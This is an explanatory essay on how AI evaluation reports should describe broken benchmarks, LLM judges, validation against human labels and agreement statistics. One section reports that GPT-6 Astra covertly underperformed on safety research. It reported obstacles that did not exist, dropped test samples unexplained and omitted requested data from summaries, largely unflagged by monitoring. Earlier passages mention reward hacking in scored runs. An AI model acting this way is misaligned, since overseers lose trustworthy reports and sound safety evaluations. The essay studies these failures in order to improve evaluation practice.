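If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have earned at least ten percentage points on broken tasks. This doesn't show whether its score is too high or too low, because one kind of error raises scores and the other lowers them. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

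OpenAI's audit also showed a weakness in using AI to check evaluations. AI agents reviewed the benchmark and a researcher judged their findings, while software engineers examined each task in teams of five. The engineers identified 249 broken tasks and the agent-led review identified 200. The largest disagreement was over tests that check too little, the flaw that makes scores too high. The engineers identified it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-led review in 4.1%.

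### When the answer key is wrong

Answer keys written by people are sometimes wrong too, and a capable model can then score too low. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right (98%).

The researchers considered using an LLM judge to check whether an agent's formula was equivalent to the expert's, since the same formula can be written in many ways. They decided that a judge would add another source of error, and instead rewrote the questions so that each answer was a number or a set of numbers.

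Astra's score was lower at first because it seemed to have got several more problems wrong. When the researchers consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case.

Chandra and colleagues describe these corrections but don't include the original score in their main results, so readers can't tell how many points the corrections added. They also disclose that, after the final runs, they accepted more than one answer to two questions because the wording didn't specify which convention to use. To save time and money, they ran each agent only once in each test condition, and they warn that another run could give a somewhat different score.

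Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the answer key can raise a score but never lower it. If the model's answer matches an error in the key, it counts as correct and nobody rechecks it. This is probably a small problem in TheoPhysEval, because its numerical answers are hard to guess and two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same number.

A larger audit found a more serious problem in benchmarks that were already widely used. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists at Yale and elsewhere to examine six of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit.

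Across the six benchmarks, the physicists attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. Some of the grading errors were basic. In one problem about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the grader, a program that compares the form of two expressions, gave the model no credit.

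Almost all of Sol's rise from 47.3% to 78.7% on Humanity's Last Exam came from removing 86 questions that the physicists judged to be faulty. The original score is equivalent to about 96 correct answers out of 202, and the new one to about 91 out of 116. The physicists examined only questions that Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs, so any faulty question that it passed stayed in the test. This method favours the model, though its true score on sound questions may well be much higher than 47.3%.

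The evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is stronger. The physicists reviewed all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had answered. They repaired 29, removed one, and used the same LLM judge before and after these changes. Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, or about 12 more correct answers.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues produced their corrected scores on all six benchmarks with an LLM judge, which can recognise that two formulas are equivalent. Chandra and colleagues made the opposite choice, but both are reasonable ways to avoid marking a correct formula wrong. An LLM judge can improve on a simple program, provided someone checks its verdicts.

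The physicists did not have access to the official solutions for CritPt, another of the six benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis, the firm that published the scores, does not report verdicts on individual questions. The physicists had to derive their own solutions, and managed to do so for 56 of the 70 problems. Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before anyone repaired a question, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differ, but the 14 missing problems are far too few to explain a gap of that size.

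### A test format that hid progress

An accurate score can still hide a difference between two models. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 included a virology test in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better at this work.

OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct statement. In SecureBio's tests with the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) pointed out the contrast in an audit of three developers' reports.

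They suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling. A model gets full credit for recognising one correct statement, so recognising the others can't raise its score. The format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

OpenAI stated in its card which format it used. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out, so OpenAI couldn't have mentioned departing from it. But OpenAI could have warned that a single-answer format might hide an improvement, as it explained clearly when it changed the format of another biology test, ProtocolQA. A warning would have been useful because a tie on a test of dangerous knowledge looks reassuring.

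### How much readers could recover

These reports differed in how much they let a reader work out about the alternative score.

| Result | Effect of the scoring | What the original report gave readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Too high if cheating counts as success | All three estimates |
| GPT-5.4's time horizon | Too high before human review | Both estimates |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code on 18 tasks | Too high as a measure of code ready to use | The test results and the human review |
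| GPT-6 Astra on TheoPhysEval | Too low before the experts corrected their solutions | An account of the corrections, but not the original score |
| o3 and o1 on the virology test | Hid a difference between the models | The answer format, but no scores in the harder format |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on CritPt | Probably much too low | A total score, with no verdicts on individual questions |

METR's most useful disclosure about GPT-5.6 Sol was its set of alternative estimates. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure and noted that some runs involved cheating, readers would not have known whether treating those runs differently would give 12 hours or 270. They could not have recalculated the time horizon themselves, because that requires the result of every run and the length of every task.

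Readers need much less information to recalculate a simple pass rate. Suppose the invented report disclosed that 30 of its model's 240 passes involved reward hacking. Readers could then calculate that counting those runs as failures lowers the raw score from 60% to 52.5%, while excluding them lowers it to about 57%.

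## Describing the language model that did the scoring

The invented report says that a language model graded its 400 outputs, but not which model did so or how. A fuller description would let readers judge how strict the grading was and repeat it if they had doubts.

| Field | What to state | What readers can't work out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, dates of use, temperature, reasoning effort | Whether the score is comparable with one from another month or another report |
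| Fine-tuning and tools | Any extra training, and any search, code or databases the judge could use | Whether outsiders can run the same judge, and whether it had trained on the test questions |
| Prompt and rubric | The text, or a redacted example, and the scoring scale | What counted as correct |
| What the judge saw | Final answer or full transcript, any reference answer, the tested model's name | Which mistakes it had a chance of noticing |
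| Verdicts per output | How many, from which models, and the rule for combining them | How much the score depends on chance or on a lenient rule |
| Missing verdicts | The number of unreadable replies, refusals and ties, and how each counted | What the percentage is a percentage of |
| Later changes | Any change to the judge, prompt or rubric after the team saw results, with the earlier score | Whether the team picked the grading that gave the score it wanted |

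Two criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* cover much of this list. Each gives half a point for minimal reporting and a full point for complete reporting. For the grader's identity, a report earns the half point by naming the base model. To earn the full point, it must also state whether the model was fine-tuned or otherwise modified, and describe any changes that could affect the results or their replication. STREAM's sample text describes a grader fine-tuned on 2,847 expert-graded answers and states that none of the current test questions were among them. Without that statement, readers couldn't rule out that the grader had been trained on expert marks for some of the test questions.

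The description of the grading process must at least briefly cover the rubric, the instructions and how the grader judged performance, for example by similarity to a model answer. Full credit also requires an example of the grader's prompt, which evaluators may redact. The report must also state whether the grader scored each answer more than once and how the evaluators combined the scores.

A report can earn full marks on both criteria and still omit details about the scoring. STREAM accepts "GPT-4o" as the name of a base model, although OpenAI released several versions under that name. Neither criterion mentions unreadable verdicts. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) also asks for the judge's temperature, which controls how much its replies vary at random.

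### How much the score depends on the judge

Reports have a strong reason to name the exact version of the model that did the scoring. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient and harshest judges were 219 points apart on the same essays. The judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a report that gave only the correlation would have made them look interchangeable.

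Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider. Scores shifted in all five, by up to 133 points. Some model names are aliases that the provider can later point at a different version. To detect any change, Sunkavalli had every judge regrade the same 12 essays during the study. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through. Reporting the date of use helps readers work out which version an alias referred to, and storing the outputs lets someone else regrade them if the judge becomes unavailable.

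A new version can also stop being useful as a judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and kept everything else the same. The new version gave the same score to 93% of 300 research proposals, and 59% of the proposals selected for the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific critique of each proposal, so someone who read only its comments would probably not have noticed the problem. On code reviews, the same version still distinguished good work from bad. Replacing Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6 caused a milder problem, raising scores by about a third of a standard deviation.

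Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of Mistral 3.2's scores but had no effect on version 3.1's. A prompt that works with one version may therefore fail with another, so a report needs to give both the prompt and the model version.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested prompts on a larger scale. They combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 judges, which all graded the same 600 answers to difficult questions. Every judge was between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. Wrong answers that the judges passed made up 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest.

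This matters for a score because wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers cancel each other out. At the average error rate of 3.5%, the short prompt would inflate a score by about 2.2 points and the long one by only 0.2, although the judges would look equally accurate. Reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to accuracy or leniency.

The high accuracy calls for some caution because the judges had access to the correct answer, and the researchers settled most of the "true" verdicts by having the same judges vote. On the 47 answers where the judges disagreed most, changing only the model changed 36.5% of verdicts.

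Other experiments found much smaller effects. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model as judges and found that their accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points, with no statistically significant differences. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, three judge models from different companies ranked 11 models in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97.

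Changing the judge seems to matter least when tasks have clear reference answers and readers care only about rankings. The invented report has open-ended tasks and makes a claim about an absolute score, so its readers have more reason to want details about the judge.

### From the judge's reply to a percentage

The judge's input limits how accurately it can score. A judge given only the final answer can't detect that the model copied it from an answer key it found. A judge given the full transcript might detect this, but the transcript also includes the model's own claims about how well the work went. The accuracy that Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured may not apply to a judge without a reference answer.

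A judge model can give different verdicts on the same item even at a temperature of zero. One judge in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at that setting. In the invented report, that rate would mean about 65 changed verdicts out of 400. Many of the changes would cancel out in the total, but anyone who looked up a single item could find a different result.

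Evaluators can ask for several verdicts on each output and take the majority, but this may improve accuracy only slightly. Yang and colleagues found that a small Qwen judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five, because it kept making the same mistakes. Combining different models can work better. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three models' ratings of how toxic or positive a sentence was, the ratings were over a third closer to people's on average. "Five verdicts per item" is therefore incomplete unless the report also states whether they came from one model. The report also needs to state how they were combined, since passing an output when any one verdict is positive gives a higher score than requiring a majority.

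Software then has to extract a verdict from each reply, but some replies don't contain one. Suppose that in the invented report, 20 of the 160 outputs that didn't receive a pass had no readable verdict. The score is 60% if the team counts them as failures, 63% if it drops them, and 65% if it counts them as passes.

Yang and colleagues found this problem in their own work. They had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points. But whenever their software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. They hadn't logged how often this happened, so they concluded they couldn't attribute the gain to the debate. They now recommend reporting the number of readable verdicts and the fallback rule.

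A report can clearly state its rule for getting a score from the judge's reply in a sentence or two. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) used the first whole number from 1 to 5 in the reply. If there was none, the judge had one more try with room for a longer answer. Refusals need a rule too, because in a test of dangerous knowledge, a filter might block the answers that matter most. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a content filter stopped the judge from scoring three items, and the researchers kept the earlier scores for those.

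Evaluators often revise a rubric after seeing how the judge applies it. This can make the grading more accurate, but it also lets them keep adjusting, even unintentionally, until the score looks right. One of STREAM's sample texts describes a team that refined its rubric while reviewing graded test responses. It doesn't specify whether those responses came from the model whose score the report gives, which readers need to know. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends repeating the comparison on data the team did not use for tuning. A team with no spare data can at least regrade every output with the final rubric and also publish the score from before the change.

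### When the judge and the tested model share a developer

A developer that grades its own model with another of its models has two conflicts of interest. The judge may favour answers from its own model family, as some studies of self-preference found. The developer also chooses the judge and the prompt, and benefits from a good result.

The effect on scores varies widely. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, used GPT-5.4 as both the judge and one of the tested models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the outputs of nine models, including GPT-5.4, the two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 percentage points higher when it judged itself than when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

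*MirrorBench* (2026) measures how convincingly a model can play a human user in a conversation, which is much more a matter of opinion. GPT-4o's score on one measure ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge, and was highest when GPT-4o was the judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff saw a similar pattern with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which judged only answers from another Gemini model. At least 96.6% of its errors were wrong answers that it passed.

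Neither result proves favouritism, because a judge may be lenient with every model. To test for favouritism, evaluators need a second judge from another developer, and both judges need to grade models from several developers. The cybersecurity audit did this and found almost no average difference between the judges across the nine models.

Developers can have good reasons to use their own judge, such as keeping an unreleased model's outputs inside the company. They can still disclose the relationship and have an outside model regrade whatever they can share. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, includes a program that lets readers check the scores by regrading stored outputs with a different judge.

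Another option is for someone else to run the evaluation. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. With this arrangement, the company whose model is being tested doesn't choose how it is graded, although a competitor has its own interests.

### When AI agents do the evaluators' work

AI agents can also write the code that runs a test, collect the outputs and draft the findings. A mistake in any of these steps can change the result, and readers won't be able to detect it from a description of the judge.

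In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without telling the people who had asked for it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers had noticed Astra abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project, an evaluation of whether models sabotage work, was stuck for days until the team switched to another model.

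OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report. One task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like work on capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so readers told only that "an OpenAI model wrote the evaluation code" would not know whether this problem could have affected a result.

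Some cases IT之家 describes would directly damage an evaluation report. In one, Astra removed some test samples from a safety evaluation without clearly explaining why. In another, a researcher asked for data that included a grading model's reasoning, and Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission in its summary.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. But the missing samples would distort a score whatever the reason they were missing. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag most of these sessions as misaligned.

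In employees' everyday use, Astra's written reasoning showed an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of safety requests. If the cases are independent, a project that makes 400 such requests has about a 63% chance of at least one such decision. The true rate may be higher, because most of the gap in the coding test remained after OpenAI removed the cases where the reasoning revealed such a decision.

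Using a model to draft an evaluation report carries a similar risk, because the model could leave out the problems that readers most need to know about. According to OpenAI's system card for the newer GPT-6.2 models, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, those models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

Reports can therefore name the model and version that did each job, state what people checked afterwards, and give the number of items at each stage. If an agent had dropped 40 of the invented evaluation's 440 tasks without reporting it, a reader could find the loss in minutes by comparing the number of original tasks with the number of graded outputs.

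### Whether a published prompt invites tuning

Some evaluators prefer to keep the judge's prompt private, because a developer could train a model to produce whatever scores well under that prompt. The concern is serious for rubrics written for a single task, which often contain most of the answer.

The concern is weaker for general grading instructions, because some of a judge's weaknesses can be exploited without seeing the instructions. Yang and colleagues added the same generic padding to answers and found that it biased even their stronger judges. There is also some evidence that tuning to a judge is harder than it sounds. Zhang and Yang revised proposals over six rounds in response to a judge and detected no moderate or large gains specific to that judge. Training a model against a judge would put far more pressure on the judge's weaknesses, though, so this result is only limited reassurance.

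Keeping the scoring prompt secret does little good when a developer grades its own model, because the developer already has the prompt and secrecy only hides it from readers and competitors. Independent evaluators who reuse a private test have a better reason for secrecy. They can publish the general instructions, the scoring scale and one example rubric, and keep the other rubrics private. STREAM allows redacted prompts, so a report that does this can still get full credit.

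### A description for the invented report

With an equally invented judge called Larch 3, the description might read:

> The judge was Larch 3 (version of 14 May 2026), which graded the outputs on 2–4 June 2026 at temperature 0 and default reasoning effort, without fine-tuning or tools. Its developer has no connection with the developer of the tested model. For each task, the judge received the question, an expert's reference answer, the rubric and the tested model's final answer, but not the transcript or the tested model's name. The appendix contains the full prompt and 45 of the 400 rubrics: 20 chosen at random and the 25 that changed during grading. The judge graded each output once. A second run on 100 random outputs gave a different verdict on seven. Nine replies had no readable verdict, and the four that still had none after one retry count as incorrect. After seeing the first results,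 the team changed 25 rubrics to accept answers in other units and regraded all 400 outputs, which raised the score from 57% to 60%. A coding agent based on Larch 3 wrote the program that ran the tasks and read the verdicts, but people wrote the findings. An engineer reviewed the code and confirmed that all 400 tasks in the original set reached the judge.

Readers can tell from this that the four missing verdicts could have added at most one point to the score, and that the rubric changes added three. Anyone who doubts those changes can read the 25 rubrics in the appendix.

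## Reporting whether the grader was checked against people

The description of Larch 3, the invented judge, lets readers work out how it arrived at 60%, but not how often its verdicts were right. Measuring that requires human labels for some of the same outputs. Validation means comparing the judge's verdicts with these labels or with another grader's verdicts.

Many researchers don't report whether they checked their LLM judge against people. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Of the 679 that used LLM judges, only 254 (37%) compared the judge with people. Another 179 used both a judge and human graders but reported no comparison, although in about three quarters of these papers both had scored at least one of the same qualities. Comparing them would probably have taken little extra work.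 Yang, Feldhus and colleagues used a language model to help produce these counts, and they report that people agreed with it on 89% of a 90-paper sample.

### Five states of validation

The invented report could be in any of five states, and one or two sentences are enough to tell readers which.

| State | What the report could say | What readers may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on this evaluation's outputs | "Two specialists, who could not see the judge's verdicts, graded a random 200 of the 400 outputs. The judge passed 90 of the 100 they marked correct and failed 70 of the 100 they marked incorrect." | The judge's error rates on this evaluation, within a margin of error |
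| Validation on a subset | "Two specialists graded the outputs for the 50 shortest tasks. Nobody checked the judge on the other 350." | How the judge did on short tasks, and little about long ones |
| Validation only in earlier work | "In an earlier evaluation, Larch 3 agreed with specialists on 85% of another model's outputs. We did not repeat the comparison." | The judge can do this kind of grading, but its error rates here are unknown |
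| Comparison only with another model | "A model from a second developer regraded all 400 outputs and agreed with Larch 3 on 92%. No person checked either model." | The score depends little on which of the two models graded, but both could be wrong |
| No validation | "Nobody compared the judge's verdicts with those of people or another model." | How often this judge passes outputs, and not how often they are correct |

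Having people label a random sample of this evaluation's outputs counts as validation on those outputs because the sample represents the ones nobody labelled, which the 50 shortest tasks would not. If a report doesn't mention validation, readers can't tell whether or how anyone checked the grader, and the safest assumption is that nobody did.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) is a good example of how to report a check on a subset. The study used a panel of language models to decide whether AI-written reviews had detected flaws planted in scientific papers. One author chose a paper at random from a set of 15 and judged the same 132 cases as the panel without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the author rejected, so the detection rate was 34.8% by the panel's verdicts and 31.1% by the author's. The study says that it lacked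 the resources to label more papers, that the result is evidence about one paper, and that nobody checked the separate panel that looked for false alarms.

Comparing a judge with a second model takes little effort and can reveal that a score depends on the choice of judge, but the two models can agree on a wrong verdict. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow research-integrity norms, the two judges disagreed with each other on only 3.7% of responses. In a sample of about 1,000 responses, each judge disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on roughly 9%.

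Adding more models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models grade the same 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated the equivalent of 3.5 independent judges for a panel of ten, and found that using different model families or prompts did not eliminate the shared errors.

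### Running a validation

The first step is to draw a random sample of the outputs, with enough from each tested model and topic to check each one separately. If passes or failures are rare, evaluators can take a fixed number of each instead. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, people labelled 225 outputs that the judge had passed and 225 that it had failed. They disagreed with the judge on 22 of the passes and 9 of the failures.

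If evaluators check equal numbers of passes and failures, they have to weight the labels to match the proportions in the full evaluation. Suppose specialists labelled 80 of Larch 3's passes and 80 of its failures, and found about 60 correct outputs among the passes and 10 among the failures. Without weighting, the judge would seem to have passed 60 of 70 correct outputs (86%) and failed 70 of 90 incorrect ones (78%). Its real rates are 90% and 70%. The figures differ because failures make up half of this sample but only 40% of the evaluation. Readers can check the weighting only if the report describes how the evaluators chose the sample.

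Next, the labellers grade the outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts or the name of the tested model. They need the same rubric and reference answer as the judge, or some disagreements will come from differences in the materials. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), one expert rated 180 outputs on forms that already showed the judge's scores. According to the paper, this probably inflated the agreement. Even so, the expert's ratings averaged 0.79 points higher than the judge's on a five-point scale, and 1.44 points higher on the outputs the judge had rated worst. The gap may well have been larger if the expert had not seen the judge's scores.

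At least two people should independently label all the outputs, or a good share of them. The same air traffic study had only one expert, so, as it acknowledges, readers can't tell how much agreement was achievable. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, had a second expert relabel 100 of the 320 responses in its check. On one difficult category, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was only 0.54 between the two experts, so the judge's 0.52 with the first expert is less poor than it looks.

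The labellers then settle their disagreements by majority vote, discussion or a third person's decision, ideally before anyone shows them the judge's verdicts. Dropping the disputed outputs is simpler, but it tends to make the judge look more accurate. If the specialists in the invented report dropped 20 of their 200 outputs, and the judge had been wrong on 10 of those, its agreement with them would rise from 80% to 83% without any change in its grading. STREAM's sample text on human grading states that graders excluded 7% of responses after discussion, so readers can assess how much the exclusions could matter.

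Finally, the evaluators count the four possible combinations:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists marked correct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Specialists marked incorrect | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The top row of this confusion table gives a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% margin of error of about six points, and the second row gives a specificity of 70%, with a margin of about nine. Readers can use these two rates to correct the headline score.

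### Why agreement alone misleads

Larch 3 agreed with the specialists on 160 of 200 outputs, or 80%. Part of that could be luck. The specialists marked 50% of outputs correct and the judge passed 60%, so if the judge had assigned its passes at random, the two would still have agreed on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% of outputs. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covered:

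κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 200 labels, the 95% margin of error around a kappa of 0.6 is about 0.11.

Suppose the tasks were easier, so that the specialists marked 180 of the 200 outputs correct, and a different judge passed all 200. Agreement would be 90%, higher than Larch 3's, even though this judge caught none of the 20 wrong answers. Chance agreement would also be 90%, so kappa would be 0.

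In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) had almost the same problem. They studied whether language models account for how past decisions shaped the data when writing prediction code for areas such as child welfare. Their judge also checked whether each response described its own code accurately. On 105 responses from newer models, it agreed with an author's labels 102 times, but kappa was 0 because it passed every response, including the three inaccurate ones.

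The judge rated 100% of the descriptions accurate and the author rated 97% accurate, so the scores were close even though kappa was 0. But three failures are too few to show whether the judge can recognise one. Zhang and Coston had also collected 45 unusual or difficult responses, on which kappa for the same measure was 0.65. They kept the judge and published all these figures. That seems reasonable for estimating how often descriptions are accurate, but it would be a poor basis for using the judge to find the inaccurate ones.

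However, kappa doesn't show whether a judge's errors tend to be lenient or strict. A strict judge that passes 70 of the 100 correct outputs and only 10 of the 100 incorrect ones would have 80% agreement with the specialists and a kappa of 0.6, the same as Larch 3's. But it would give the tested model a raw score of 40%, while Larch 3 gives 60% and the specialists give 50%.

### What Rao and Callison-Burch ask authors to report

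Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, reviewed how 24 papers on LLM judges reported agreement. The papers rarely explained how they handled ties, unreadable verdicts or cases where the judge declined to decide.

These choices change the result. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, a person and a judge each grade 100 answers and may reply "cannot assess". If the evaluators drop every answer where either gave that reply, agreement is 71% on the remaining 70. Agreement is 70% if they count "cannot assess" as a failure, and 60% if they treat it as a third verdict. These figures measure different things, and the 71% applies only to answers that both graded.

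They also point out that when verdicts are pass or fail, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal. For Larch 3, all five are 0.61. A report that listed them all would seem to have five pieces of supporting evidence when it had one. This is more of a warning than a finding about common practice, because the reviewed papers that gave several correlations mostly used graded scores, for which the statistics can differ.

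Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting kappa alongside the percentage of agreement because kappa falls below the correlation when the judge and the people pass different shares of outputs. But the gap can be small. Larch 3 inflates the score by ten points, yet its kappa is only 0.01 below its correlation. The confusion table makes the inflation obvious, and Rao and Callison-Burch ask for that too, or at least for precision (the share of the judge's passes that are correct) and recall (another name for sensitivity).

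Besides these statistics, their 11-point checklist includes the type of verdict, the share of outputs without a usable verdict and the level at which authors measured agreement. The level is important for rubrics with many criteria. Suppose a judge is right on 98% of criteria and each task has 56 of them, as in the legal benchmark in Anthropic's system card. If its mistakes were independent, it would get every criterion right on only about a third of tasks. Mistakes tend to cluster, so the real share would probably be higher, but "98% agreement" would still be a misleading description of a score that requires meeting every criterion.

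### Separating a steady shift from random error

Two graders can disagree because one is consistently stricter or because their verdicts vary unpredictably. A single agreement statistic may be equally low in both cases. Evaluators can correct for consistent strictness by adjusting the scores or revising the prompt, but if the verdicts vary unpredictably, they need more gradings per output or a better judge.

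Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, use regression to tell the two apart. People and judges grade the same outputs, and the evaluators record who gave each score and which model wrote the output. In the simplest version that compares two models, they fit

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

Here φ is an underlying score on a continuous scale, which the method divides into bands for the marks 1 to 10. "Grader" is +1 for the judge and −1 for the person, so the judge's average difference from the person is 2β₁. "Model" is coded the same way for the two tested models. The evaluators can therefore compare the models and measure the judge's strictness in one analysis.

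Adding a term for each pairing of grader and model shows whether a grader gives higher scores to outputs from its own model family. A term for each question shows whether some questions are harder, and a term for length shows whether a grader gives higher scores to longer answers. The fit also gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

In one of the paper's examples, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that works for any number of graders, was below zero, meaning agreement was worse than chance. In the regression, the human graders gave consistently higher scores than the automated ones, and there was little sign that any grader scored particular questions unusually. When the researchers removed this consistent difference and recalculated alpha, it rose substantially, which showed that most of the apparent disagreement came from the automated graders being stricter.

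All the examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how often real disagreements have this cause. The extra terms need extra labels, and a team with 40 labels couldn't estimate many terms. The underlying scale has no natural unit, so a report should convert the effects back into marks.

### When a validation does not carry over

The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short guide to this framework, advises evaluators to assess a judge for the task at hand. A judge that did well in an earlier validation can do worse when the tested model, the topic or the style of the outputs changes.

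Zhang and Coston validated their judge on one group of models, then checked it again when they added newer ones. The judge still agreed with the author about 90% of the time on whether a response acknowledged that past decisions had affected the data, but kappa fell from between 0.81 and 0.89 to 0.53, largely because one label had become much more common. When a new model came out during the study, they labelled another 21 responses. On a different measure, the judge agreed with the author on only 16 of those, compared with 92 of the earlier 105. The sample is too small to show that the judge had become worse, but nobody would have noticed that possibility without the extra labels.

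A change of topic can matter more. When Mistral Large graded Gemma's answers in Fiedler's study, Youden's J was 0.40 in maths but 0.09 in biology, so validating the grader on maths alone would not have revealed that its biology verdicts were little better than chance.

The style of the answers also matters, particularly if the grader was previously validated on answers written by people. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human grader, with 0.5 as the passing mark. Compared with one expert's grades, the model scored 0.60 on solutions written by people and 0 on solutions written by language models. Its correlation with human grades for whether the result was correct also fell, from 0.76 on the human-written solutions to 0.62 on the model-written ones. A single expert provides limited evidence for the first comparison, but the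 drop is relevant because AI evaluations grade answers written by models.

The cases in a long-running evaluation can change as users or policies change, even if the judge stays fixed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls the resulting loss of agreement "judge drift".

Zhang and Yang recommend that when the judge changes, the new version regrade a fixed set of outputs from the same field before it scores anything important. If the new judge can no longer separate good outputs from bad, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks the outputs differently, the team has to regrade the old outputs with it. Simply adjusting the scores is enough only when they have all moved by about the same amount.

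A report that relies on an earlier validation should state the judge version, tested models, topics and date of that validation, so that readers can see what has changed since.

### When the human labels are wrong

Everything so far treats people's verdicts as the truth, but readers often have little information to judge that assumption. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 recent papers on long-form text generation for 20 details about human evaluation, such as who the labellers were and what instructions they received. Even brief mentions counted, yet the median paper included only seven of the details.

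Most papers gave the number of labelled samples (85%) and the number of labellers (77%). Only 46% reported how much the labellers agreed, and around 30% described how they settled disagreements. None used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how large a sample needs to be. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used the labels to validate LLM judges. Their own paper is inconsistent about its labellers' agreement on yes-or-no questions, giving it as 81% with a kappa of 0.51 in one place and 73% with a kappa of 0.54 in another.

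Even well-documented experts may be a weak standard on hard material. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed on the better report 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An LLM judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time.

The judge agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other. An excellent judge could produce this result. If each expert independently picked the better report 70% of the time, two of them would agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, and a perfect judge would agree with each expert in 70%. But the results are also compatible with a judge whose choices favor a style the experts also like. With only ten pairs of reports, the 95% interval around 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

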